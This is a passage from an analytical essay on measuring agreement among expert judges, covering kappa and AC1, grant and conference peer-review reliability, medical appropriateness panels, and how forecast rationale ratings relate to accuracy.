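Percent agreement is the chance that an author would get the same verdict from either judge. Kappa measures how much better the judges agree than two people who give each verdict as often as the judges do, but without looking at the reports. In the lopsided batch, such people would already agree 89 per cent of the time, so the judges have little room to do better. AC1 is meant to measure agreement after removing matches due to chance. It assumes that judges guess only when a report is hard to classify, so if most reports are easy, few matches are due to chance.

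Kappa can be low when nearly all the reports in a batch fall into one category, even if the judges are accurate and usually agree. Gwet calls this a paradox. Suppose two judges each classify 95 per cent of reports correctly, whether the reports are acceptable or poor, and make their mistakes independently. If half the reports are poor, the judges agree on 90.5 per cent of all reports and kappa is .81. If only 2 per cent are poor, the judges are just as accurate and agree just as often, but kappa is .25.

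However, their verdicts of "poor" are much less trustworthy in the batch with few poor reports, and a low kappa rightly reflects this. In that batch, 72 per cent of the reports that either judge calls poor are acceptable, so an agency that acted on those verdicts would mostly punish acceptable work.

AC1 can be too high. Two judges who never read the reports, and who each call a random 94 per cent of them acceptable, would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of .87. A supporter of AC1 can reply that real judges do read the reports and that kappa treats much of their genuine agreement as chance. Counts of verdicts can't settle this, because they don't show why two judges agreed.

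With two categories, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient always sets chance agreement at one half instead of estimating it from the verdicts. This gives .84 for both batches. But it too would be high, at .77, for the judges who never read the reports.

The organisation should publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these coefficients. If it wants to find poor reports, the most useful figure is the share of one judge's "poor" verdicts that a second judge confirms, which is only a third. Kappa reflects this low agreement, unlike AC1, but it is a poor basis for comparing studies because, as Stemler notes, two studies' kappas are comparable only when the categories are equally common in both. In the experiment on literary prose, part of the rise in the trained readers' kappa for writing quality after fine-tuning may have occurred only because their choices were more evenly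 split.

Oddly, Cohen's kappa is also higher, for the same number of disputes, when one judge is stricter than the other, because the difference makes chance agreement less likely. If one judge had passed all eight disputed reports and the other had failed them, it would rise slightly, to .31. Fleiss's kappa, which pools the two judges' verdicts, would stay at .29.

### Agreement among the best proposals

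Numerical coefficients have a similar weakness when the items hardly differ. In 2018, Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. They estimated a reliability of exactly zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to .14. Other writers later cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested that view on two sets of scores that covered both good and bad proposals. One set came from 72 proposals that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reviewed, and the other from a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications. Reliability was .37 for AIBS and .34 for NIH with a single reviewer, and .64 and .61 for the average of three reviewers.

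They then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated reliability for only the best ones. In both sets, the estimate was zero or almost zero until the subset included about the top 70 per cent. For subsets of the worst proposals, it stayed near zero until they included more than about the bottom 40 to 45 per cent. Removing the weak proposals reduces the real differences among those left but not the noise in reviewers' scores, an effect called restriction of range.

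With few reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical methods can also estimate single-judge reliability as exactly zero when the true value is slightly higher. In Erosheva and colleagues' illustration, the true value is only about .04, so this error matters less than the restricted range.

Their method probably exaggerates the drop, because they used the same scores to pick the best proposals and to estimate reliability. Selecting this way narrows the spread of the proposals' averages but not the spread of scores within each proposal. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, single-judge reliability is .34, and each proposal has three reviewers. If only the half with the best averages is kept, the formula gives a reliability of zero, but if new reviewers scored that half, their scores would correlate with each other at .24.

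Pier and colleagues used new reviewers, so this problem doesn't explain their estimate of zero. On the same assumptions, new reviewers' scores for the best 18 per cent of proposals, roughly the funded share, should correlate at about .10 if the original selection was perfect, and at .21 if it rested on the average of three reviewers. The interval of 0 to .14 includes .10 but not .21. Restriction of range therefore explains much, and possibly all, of the fall from .34.

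Reviewers who can't rank the best proposals may still be good at picking out the weak ones. A funder that wants to reject the weakest third can rely on them with some confidence, but one that can pay for only the best fifth has to choose between proposals that they distinguish poorly. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might do better if asked to compare only the strongest proposals, but testing this would require a new study.

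They also suggest reporting the noise in points, or the chance of a wrong decision, instead of a reliability coefficient. For the 55 best AIBS proposals, they put the error variance of one score at .386, a typical error of 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The average of three reviewers would have a typical error of 0.36 points. A proposal whose true score was 0.2 points above the funding line would then fall below it about 29 per cent of the time. A funder can weigh that figure against the cost of hiring more reviewers, which is hard to do with a reliability of zero.

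Low agreement isn't necessarily the reviewers' fault. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes it mainly to the many ways a proposal can be good or bad. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for other explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found, for example, that reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the effects were small.

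The article on language models correctly adds that low agreement between reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them. The limit is the square root of single-judge reliability, as it is for validity. With a reliability of .34, a method that perfectly reproduced the average view of all reviewers would correlate with one reviewer's scores at .58, which is higher than the .34 expected between two reviewers.

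### Experts comparing research ideas

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures that are hard to reconcile, both for the same experts. In the study, 105 computer science researchers compared pairs of research proposals written by AI systems, without knowing which system had written which. For each pair, an expert chose proposal A, proposal B, a tie or "both bad". For overall quality, the question was which idea the expert would rather invest time and resources in. The experts cast more than 6,000 votes.

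On pairs with more than one vote, Chen and colleagues report 56.8 per cent agreement on overall quality and a Krippendorff's alpha of .61, and they conclude that the experts reached a meaningful consensus. But if the experts had only two equally common options, 56.8 per cent agreement would give a kappa of (.568 − .50)/.50, or .14. Ties complicate the calculation, and Chen and colleagues say that they counted a tie as half a vote for each side. About 44 per cent of verdicts went to A, 45 per cent to B and 11 per cent to neither, which allows a rough check:

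| How 56.8% might count ties | Chance agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| No ties, two equal options | 50% | .14 |
| Half credit when only one expert chose a tie | 51% | .13 |
| Credit only for the same verdict: A, B or tie | 41% | .27 |

None of these comes near .61, which would require the experts to agree on roughly 77 to 81 per cent of pairs. Treating the verdicts as numbers, with a tie halfway between A and B, raises the result to .39 at most. Chen and colleagues don't say which version of alpha they used, or whether they applied it to single verdicts or to averages. The sample size is also unclear. They describe 3,888 comparisons that at least two experts judged, which would take at least 7,776 votes, but the leaderboard's totals imply only about 6,440. Perhaps 3,888 is the number of votes.

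Another of their results suggests how they calculated the 56.8 per cent. They also asked AI models to predict the experts' verdicts, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 72.6 per cent of them on overall quality, with ties counting half. Suppose each expert sides with the majority view of a pair with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals .568 when p is .684. Even a model that always knew the majority view could match only 68.4 per cent of the verdicts, which is below Gemini's score, and the limit is lower still if p varies from pair to pair. The same limit holds if ties get half credit. If the 56.8 per cent counts only identical verdicts, the limit rises to about 78 per cent, which is above Gemini's score. The most plausible chance-corrected figure is therefore .27, unless the pairs with several votes were harder than the rest.

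One expert's verdict on a pair of ideas is thus a weak predictor of another expert's. The ranking of the systems is much more reliable, because each system took part in about 540 comparisons. If those were independent, the standard error of a system's win rate would be about 2 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly recalculated the ranking with a random half of the experts, it correlated at .98 on average with the full ranking. This somewhat overstates the stability, because the full ranking includes the verdicts of the same half. Correlating two separate halves would be a stricter test. The systems also differ widely in quality, so the correlation could be high even if the order of systems with similar scores were unstable.

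Adjusting for length changed the ranking more than removing half the experts did. The adjusted ranking for overall quality correlated at only .84 with the original. Between systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8 per cent of the time. They may have been rewarding useful detail, in which case the adjustment removes real quality, or they may have shared a bias toward length. We can't tell which from their agreement with one another. The study supports a claim about which systems' proposals these researchers prefer on average, but not about which ideas would succeed if someone carried them out.

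### "Fair", "good" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word, and the most popular words come from two scales. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed one for kappa in 1977 and called its divisions arbitrary. Domenic Cicchetti published the other in 1994 as guidance for psychological tests.

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | fair | poor |
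| .50 | moderate | fair |
| .65 | substantial | good |
| .85 | almost perfect | excellent |

The label for a level of agreement depends on the scale, and even more on the coefficient. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two judges who agreed 92 per cent of the time is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewers for scientific journals and found an average of .34 for ICCs and squared correlations, but .17 for kappa. The two averages come from different studies, but some of the gap probably arises because unweighted kappa gives no credit for near misses.

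Labels also hide the uncertainty in a reliability estimate. The reliability of three AIBS reviewers was .64, which is "good" on Cicchetti's scale, but its 95 per cent interval ran from .46 ("fair") to .76 ("excellent"). Neither scale accounts for how the organisation will use the grades.

An error rate is more useful than a label. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) uses reliability to calculate a minimum for the share of selected candidates who should not have been selected. The true share can be higher if the judges share a bias. For the mixed and like-minded panels from the first section, suppose that quality and grades follow a bell curve and that each panel selects the better half of a large batch of reports:

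| | Mixed panel | Like-minded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | .67 | .82 |
| Cicchetti's label | good | excellent |
| Minimum share of wrong selections, from reliability | 20% | 14% |
| Actual share of wrong selections, from validity | 25% | 28% |

The panel with the better label makes more mistakes, because the labels, like reliability itself, count shared bias as agreement.

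## Checking the grades against other experts

The most direct test of whether a panel's grades represent its profession is to have a second panel, chosen the same way, grade the same items. If the two panels disagree, the grades depend partly on who was invited. Few organisations run this test, but medical researchers and the organisers of a machine-learning conference have.

### Three panels for each treatment

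In the RAND/UCLA method, a panel of doctors rates a treatment for hypothetical patients, meets, and then rates it again. Health services apply these ratings to real patients, so it matters whether another panel would have given the same ratings. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this for hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and coronary revascularisation (bypass surgery or angioplasty to restore blood flow to the heart). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers used stratified random sampling to draw three nine-member panels for each treatment. Each panel included several specialties.

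The three panels separately rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9. The researchers used the final ratings to classify the treatment in each scenario as inappropriate or not, a classification used to detect overuse. For revascularisation, they also classified it as necessary or not, which is used to detect underuse.

| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa | Estimated share of scenarios with this verdict | Estimated chance that a second panel confirms it |
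|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation inappropriate | 94–96% | .52 | 6% | 55% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | .51 | 36% | 69% |
| Revascularisation necessary | 92–93% | .83 | 34% | 89% |

(The estimates assume that the three-way kappa pools the panels' verdicts, as Fleiss's does.)

Kappa for overuse of revascularisation is low despite the high agreement because verdicts of overuse were rare, and a second panel would have confirmed them only slightly more than half the time. Kappa for hysterectomy is almost the same, but the panels disagreed about far more scenarios.

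One hysterectomy panel also seems to have been unusual. When three panels split over a yes-or-no verdict, one always disagrees with the other two, so the agreement rates between pairs of panels (88, 70 and 74 per cent) determine how often each panel was the odd one out. One panel disagreed with both others in about 22 per cent of scenarios, and the other two did so in about 8 and 4 per cent. The researchers had drawn all three panels from the same list in the same way. The difference may have come from who was drawn or from how the discussion went. An organisation that had convened only the unusual panel would not have noticed anything wrong.

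Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to people who had received these treatments. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent between panels, which presumably means the highest share was twice the lowest. The share classed as necessary varied by 20 per cent.

Panels can agree about nearly every patient and still differ this much, because overuse is rare. Suppose one panel's criteria class 40 of 1,000 operations as inappropriate, and another's class the same 40 and 40 more. The panels agree on 96 per cent of the operations, but the second finds twice as much overuse. Real patients also cluster in certain scenarios, so a disagreement about one scenario can affect many of them. A smaller percentage difference can involve more patients. If two panels class 500 and 600 of the operations as necessary, their totals differ by only 20 per cent, but they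 disagree about at least 100 patients, compared with 40 in the first example.

Shekelle and colleagues conclude that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves guide individual patients' care. Comparing two hospitals is safer because the same panel's strictness applies to both. But if one hospital treats many patients who fit a disputed scenario, the choice of panel could still decide which hospital looks worse.

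*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a later review of 37 studies, was more favourable. It reported kappas of .52 to .83 between panels for bypass surgery and hysterectomy. The lowest and highest values match the 1998 figures for revascularisation, and Shekelle is a co-author of the review, so it may add little new evidence on agreement between panels.

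### Three panels on cataract surgery

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel made up entirely of ophthalmologists with two panels of mixed specialties, one that met in person and one that worked by post. The panels rated 2,894 scenarios. The researchers then matched the records of 1,020 actual operations to the scenarios and found that the operations fell under only 259 of the scenarios.

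| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel that met | Mixed panel by post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios classed as inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Actual operations classed as appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Actual operations classed as uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Actual operations classed as inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

The two mixed panels gave similar results on the scenarios, while the ophthalmologists were much more favourable to surgery. On the actual operations, the ophthalmologists' results looked similar to those of the mixed panel that met, and the postal panel's differed. The ophthalmologists probably stood out less here because few real patients fitted the scenarios that divided the specialties. An organisation should therefore compare panels on the mix of items it actually grades, and look separately at any rare verdict with serious consequences. The small shares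 of inappropriate operations in the three columns amount to about 1, 19 and 36 patients.

Across all the scenarios, the weighted kappa for the three panels was .53. The postal panel may have been unsure more often because its members could not meet to clear up misunderstandings. But there was only one panel of each type, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the format from ordinary variation between panels, which the hysterectomy results suggest can be large.

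### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014, its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two committees both review about 10 per cent of the submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand to cover the necessary expertise. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, read the authors' reply, discussed the paper and made its own decision.

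The area chairs in 2014 knew which papers were duplicates. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference without telling the committees which papers were duplicates (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
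| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | .55 | .59 |

A second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the committees' improvement over chance at 31 per cent in 2014 and 35 per cent in 2021, equivalent to kappas of .31 and .35.

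Many splits were close calls. The share of splits in 2021 falls to 16 per cent if we count a paper as consistent when one committee's decision was marginal and a one-step change would have matched the other's. When chairs later gave feedback on split papers, they described the paper as borderline in 48 per cent of answers, stood by their own committee in 45 per cent, and said the other committee was right in 7 per cent. In some cases, the committees differed in more than taste because one had found a wrong proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. But the chairs commented on only 99 of the 203 split papers, and those who answered may have been the more diligent ones.

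The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special notice and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Some features of the 2021 experiment may have distorted the result. Authors sometimes wrote a full reply only to the committee that had given them better scores, which would make the committees disagree more. Authors also withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the reviews, so the committees could not split on those. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves out the withdrawn papers and finds that the committees split on 26.6 per cent of the rest.

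Huang considers the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of this kind. Huang used public scores from ICLR, a similar conference, from 2017 to 2025 to simulate second committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers.

### Why splitting one panel is not enough

Splitting one panel in half and comparing the halves would take much less work. Huang did this with 18,740 ICLR papers. The halves disagreed on 29.6 per cent of them, close to the 29.4 per cent that the simulation predicted. But when Huang adapted the simulation to NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per committee, it predicted too much agreement. The predicted share of disagreements was 21.9 per cent, compared with an actual 26.6 per cent, and the predicted correlation between average scores was .67, compared with an actual .59.

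One explanation is that both halves of a committee take part in the same discussion. If reviewers move towards one another during it, the split-half test counts their convergence as a sign of the paper's quality. Huang notes that chance in the chairs' final decisions could account for the missing splits, but such chance would not explain the gap in the correlation between scores. The evidence is only suggestive, because the simulation fits much better with three reviewers per committee, and Huang had to infer the usual number from an unofficial copy of the reviews.

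The 2014 data point the same way. After removing severity, Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 1.28 for what a paper's reviewers had in common and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion. They took 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or .50, as the expected correlation between committees, close to the actual .55. But .50 is the expected correlation between two reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, it is

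1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = .75

The actual correlation of .55 (standard error .065) is well below that. In the three-part model, this implies that only about .94 of the 1.28 was common to both committees, and the other .34 was specific to one of them.

In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between two separate committees' scores rose only from .575 before discussion to .586 afterwards. If the discussions mainly corrected mistakes, the two sets of scores should have moved closer together than that.

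### Sending a sample to outside experts

An organisation that can't afford a second full panel can send a random sample of its items to outside experts. Suppose the agency's three analysts, who share an office, grade 400 intelligence reports a year. The agency draws 100 of them at random and recruits fifteen analysts from other offices, who did not train with the panel and do not see its grades. (Sending only its best reports would lower the correlations, as happened with the best research proposals.)

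Ten of the 100 reports are anchors, which all fifteen outsiders grade. Each of the other ninety goes to three outsiders from different offices, so each outsider grades 28 reports. An outsider who grades the anchors half a point below the group's average is probably harsh elsewhere too, so the agency can add half a point to that person's other grades.

This correction adds noise. Suppose a single grade has a variance of 1 once severity is removed, and the outsider's own error accounts for .60 of it. The estimate of an outsider's severity then has an error variance of .06 with ten anchors and .12 with five. Differences in severity among the NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had a variance of about .09 on this scale. If the outsiders differ by that much, correcting with ten anchors helps slightly, but correcting with five makes the grades worse. The agency can also reuse the anchors in next year's batch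 to check whether its own analysts' standards have drifted.

Suppose the grades, corrected for severity, give these average correlations:

| Pair of judges | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two in-house analysts | .60 |
| Two outsiders | .40 |
| One in-house analyst and one outsider | .40 |

The outsiders may agree less with one another just because their grades are noisier, so their lower agreement doesn't show that the in-house panel is unusual. If both groups were judging the same qualities, an in-house analyst and an outsider would correlate at √(.60 × .40), or .49. The actual correlation of .40 suggests that the in-house analysts share something that the outsiders do not.

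The agency can make the same comparison with average grades. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three in-house analysts has a reliability of .818, and the average of three outsiders has a reliability of .667. With the correlations in the table, the two averages correlate at .603. Spearman's correction for unreliability then gives

.603 / √(.818 × .667) = .82

A value of 1 would mean the two groups ranked the reports identically, apart from random error. The square of .82 is .67, so about a third of what the in-house analysts agree on is specific to their office, assuming the outsiders share only what the whole profession shares.

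The director probably cares more about the grades the agency actually uses, which include the in-house panel's random error. To find how well they follow the profession's average view, the agency should correct only for the outsiders' unreliability:

.603 / √.667 = .74

This is the like-minded panel from earlier sections, whose correlation with the profession's average view was also .74. Here the agency has estimated that correlation without knowing how much of the panel's bias came from the office. The one-sided correction doesn't use the panel's own reliability, so it also works for grades that the panel settled in discussion.

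The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 reports, the 95 per cent interval for the fully corrected correlation runs from about .62 to .97, even if the reliabilities are exact. With 40 reports it would run from .49 to above 1, and the agency could not tell whether its panel was unusual.

Correlations also don't measure whether one group grades more harshly than the other, so the agency should compare average grades and pass rates. It can then ask both groups to explain their grades on the reports where they differ most, in case one group has found a factual error that the other missed.

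Outsiders can also revise the panel's criteria. Leape, Hilborne and colleagues (1996), in *The Appropriateness of Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery in Academic Medical Centers*, judged operations by an expert panel's criteria and by a version that cardiac surgeons had revised. This shows how changing the criteria affects the results, but outsiders who start from the panel's ratings may keep some that they would not have chosen themselves. Having outsiders grade without seeing the panel's work is a better test of independent agreement.

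### Leaving out one judge at a time

An organisation with no access to outside experts can remove each judge in turn and recalculate the grades. If removing one judge changes the grades a great deal, they depend on that person, and the organisation should find out why.

Dorussen, Lenz and Blavoukos (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews*, used a version of this test on interviews with 77 experts about the positions of governments and institutions on a draft constitution for the European Union. The interviewers had named a "leading" expert for each country. If these experts were the best informed, including them should have raised agreement, but it made little difference. Even when the experts on a country agreed, they could have shared a mistaken idea of its government's position, perhaps from reading the same newspapers.

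Leaving out one judge can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares, because the remaining judges still have it. Shared bias actually makes a panel look more stable. For the like-minded panel of three, the average of any two judges correlates at .96 with the average of all three. For the mixed panel, the correlation is .93, even though that panel follows the target more closely.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment included 24 papers on which the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Removing any one reviewer would have left the others unanimous, so nobody looking at only one committee would have suspected that the verdict depended on who reviewed the paper.

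### Errors that both panels share

Agreement between two panels from the same profession is also weak evidence that either is right, because both may share the profession's bias. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, whose decisions would be consistent but not correct.

Experts from another profession can help reveal such a habit. Two panels of only ophthalmologists might well have agreed that cataract surgery is almost never inappropriate, but the mixed panels classed it as inappropriate in about 7 per cent of scenarios. The difference between 0.4 and 7 per cent shows that specialty may matter, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

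Dorussen and colleagues point out that experts who are usually wrong also agree more often than not. If each expert independently has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority verdicts of two panels of three will match 66 per cent of the time. They will match just as often if each expert has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, but most of the matching verdicts will then be wrong.

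The same problem arises when the judges are AI models. *APRES* (2026) based a test on the NeurIPS experiments, using language models instead of human committees, and found that the models disagreed less than the humans had. Models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, were especially consistent with each other. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies. Even models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text.

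Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be better than making the same errors every time, because it can stop committees from always rejecting a particular type of paper. This is reasonable for conferences, since an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and meet reviewers with different prejudices. It is much less persuasive for surgery, because a patient can't undo an unnecessary hysterectomy.

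## Checking the grades against what later happens

Comparing two panels can't reveal a mistake that both make, but a later outcome sometimes can. If analysts predict in an intelligence report that a government will fall within a year, judges can grade the report now and check the prediction a year later. Researchers call an outside measure like this a criterion. A criterion has its own errors, though, and it may not measure the quality that the judges meant to grade.

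### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments suit this test because people give a probability, often explain it in writing, and later learn what happened. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, one forecaster put the chance at 2 per cent, explaining that time was running out and Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

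The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 2 per cent that talks will resume scores .0004 if they don't and .96 if they do. A forecast of 50 per cent scores .25 either way.

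Some questions are much easier than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd's, which they defined as the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. They subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive result means the forecaster did better. They also measured each forecaster's accuracy over a season by comparing their score on each question with everyone else's and averaging the results. This measure covers the whole time a question was open, so people who update their forecasts well do better on it.

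### Fifty-eight thousand ratings

Forecasters in the tournament rated the written rationales. In the final season, they saw selected rationales as "tips" on questions they had already answered, without the probabilities the writers had given, and rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5. Their rubric came from the tournament's training, which taught forecasters to compare a question with similar past cases, use statistics and consider other perspectives, among other things. Karvetski and colleagues kept only rationales of at least ten words that had at least three ratings and concerned yes-or-no questions. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about 11 ratings each.

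For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, favouring evidence for one side, or expressing extreme confidence. A regression weighted the patterns by how well they had predicted accuracy in the first three seasons and combined them into one composite score for each rationale from the fourth season.

Karvetski and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a separate forecasting study from 2025. These are the correlations with accuracy:

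| | Human ratings | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 5,190 single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| Tournament, 141 forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| 2025 study, 42,809 single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| 2025 study, 2,221 forecasters | .33 | .46 |

In the tournament, a rationale's average rating barely predicted whether the forecast would beat the crowd (.07). The composite did better (.23), but the comparison favored it. The language model, unlike the human raters, saw the forecaster's probability. In the main analysis of the tournament, the pattern with the largest weight was whether that probability matched the reasoning, which no human rater could have checked. The regression also tuned the composite to predict accuracy, whereas the humans were rating usefulness. So the gap doesn't show that a language model reads rationales better than people do.

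### Noisy grades and wrong grades

A correlation of .07 could mean that the raters' grades were mostly noise, or that they consistently measured something other than accuracy. Two raters' grades correlated at .33 on average, about the same as for the fifteen judges who assessed intelligence reports. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 11 such ratings would have a reliability of about .84. But some rationales had only three ratings, and different people rated different rationales, which added noise because some graded more harshly than others. If .75 is a fair guess at the overall reliability, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only from .07 to .07/√.75, or .08. With a reliability of .60, about right for three ratings, it would be .09. The raters' average grades were therefore fairly repeatable, and adding more raters would have barely changed the grades or their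 correlation with accuracy.

Much of the raters' agreement reflected length. Average ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count, so length accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in ratings. Yet length was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of these forecasts (−.03), which makes this a shared bias in the three-part model. Removing the part of the ratings that follows length would raise their correlation with accuracy from .07 to about .11, which suggests that length was only part of the problem. The raters also gave little weight to extreme confidence, the feature most strongly associated with lower accuracy when Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns together. In other respects they judged well. They tended to reward facts and concrete reasoning, which went with higher accuracy, and to mark down gut feeling, which went with lower.

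The ratings were more useful for spotting bad forecasts than good ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine groups by average rating, forecast accuracy improved across the lowest three groups and then levelled off. An agency could reasonably send back the worst-rated reports for more work, but these results give it little reason to trust a report rated 4.5 more than one rated 3.5.

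Rewarding high grades could also change how people write without making them more accurate. The tournament had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Among people new to a season, those with training wrote an average of 42.5 words per rationale, and those without it wrote 29.0. The trained forecasters' rationales also showed more statistical reasoning, even after adjusting for length. But Karvetski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of training on accuracy in this group of 413 people, although the effect in one season favored training.

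### One outcome and many outcomes

A single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 per cent while the crowd says 50 per cent. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is .09 and the crowd's is .25. If it doesn't, the forecaster's score is .49 and the crowd's is still .25. The better forecast gets the worse score three times in ten. Over a hundred independent questions of this kind, the forecaster's average would beat the crowd's about 98 per cent of the time.

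This noise keeps any correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts low. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with the same person's accuracy in the next, but at only .13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Their season measure also gave credit for answering more questions, so part of the .70 reflects steady participation. A rating that correlates at .07 with single forecasts looks less weak when compared with .13 than with a perfect correlation of 1.

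Averaging scores over many forecasts raises the highest correlation that a measure of skill can reach with them, by the same arithmetic that makes a panel more reliable than one judge. If lasting skill accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in single-forecast scores, which roughly fits these figures, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only √.03, or .17, with one score. The average of twenty scores would have a reliability of .38, so the correlation would rise to .62. With a hundred scores, it would be .87.

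Averaging the ratings also helps, because a forecaster's average over ten or more rationales is steadier than the rating of one. The same human ratings can therefore correlate at .07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at .40 with the accuracy of forecasters. Average grades could help an agency decide which analysts to promote, but the grade on a single report would be little help to an official deciding whether to believe it.

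The correlation between rationale length and accuracy also differs between the two levels. Across the whole tournament, it was almost zero for single forecasts but .24 for forecasters. People who write more may put more effort into the whole task, including the updates that the season measure rewards. A preference for long rationales could therefore be a bias when judging single forecasts but partly valid when judging forecasters.

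Noise in the outcomes can't fully explain why the human ratings reached only .07, because the composite reached .23 against the same outcomes. Both figures are less precise than 5,190 forecasts would suggest, since there were only 87 questions, with about sixty forecasts per question. When an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts on that question do badly, and if several of their rationales share a style, that style looks bad by chance.

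An agency that wants to run this test on its own reports would need about 1,600 independent forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of .07. With forty reports, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of .07 would run from −.25 to .37. Detecting a correlation of .40 between forecasters' average grades and their accuracy would take only about 47 forecasters, though each would need enough graded and resolved forecasts to average. If the agency has that many resolved forecasts from each analyst, their track records are probably a better guide than the grades. In the tournament, the next season's accuracy correlated at .70 with past accuracy and at .55 with the composite.

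### The 2025 forecasts

In the 2025 study, people forecast numerical quantities by giving a median and a likely range, and other participants rated how helpful the rationales were for updating their own forecasts. These ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, which Karvetski and colleagues applied with its old weights.

The composite's correlation with single forecasts was .16, slightly below its .19 across the whole tournament. The correlation for human ratings rose from .07 to .19. Raters may judge accuracy better when asked whether a rationale would change their own forecast than when asked how well it follows a checklist. A numerical outcome also gives more information about a forecast than a yes or no. But the questions, forecasters and accuracy measure also differed, so the cause remains uncertain. Raters still preferred longer rationales,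 with a correlation of .53 between their ratings and the square root of the word count.

The composite worked about as well in the 2025 study as it did for events in 2011 to 2015. The 2025 study's outcomes came after GPT-4o's training data ended. This addresses the worry that GPT-4o may have learned from its training text how the earlier events turned out, and marked down the reasoning of people who proved wrong.

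### Accuracy as a criterion

A rationale can be useful even when its author's forecast is poor. For example, a forecaster might find an election timetable that nobody else has noticed, then greatly overestimate the chance that the government loses. Readers who see only the rationale would be right to call it useful. The correlation of .07 shows that the tournament's ratings were a bad guide to forecast accuracy, but it doesn't show that they were bad ratings of usefulness.

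A better test of a rationale's usefulness would be whether people's own forecasts improved after they read it. The tournament let raters revise their forecasts after each rating, so the data for this test may exist, but Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse the revisions.

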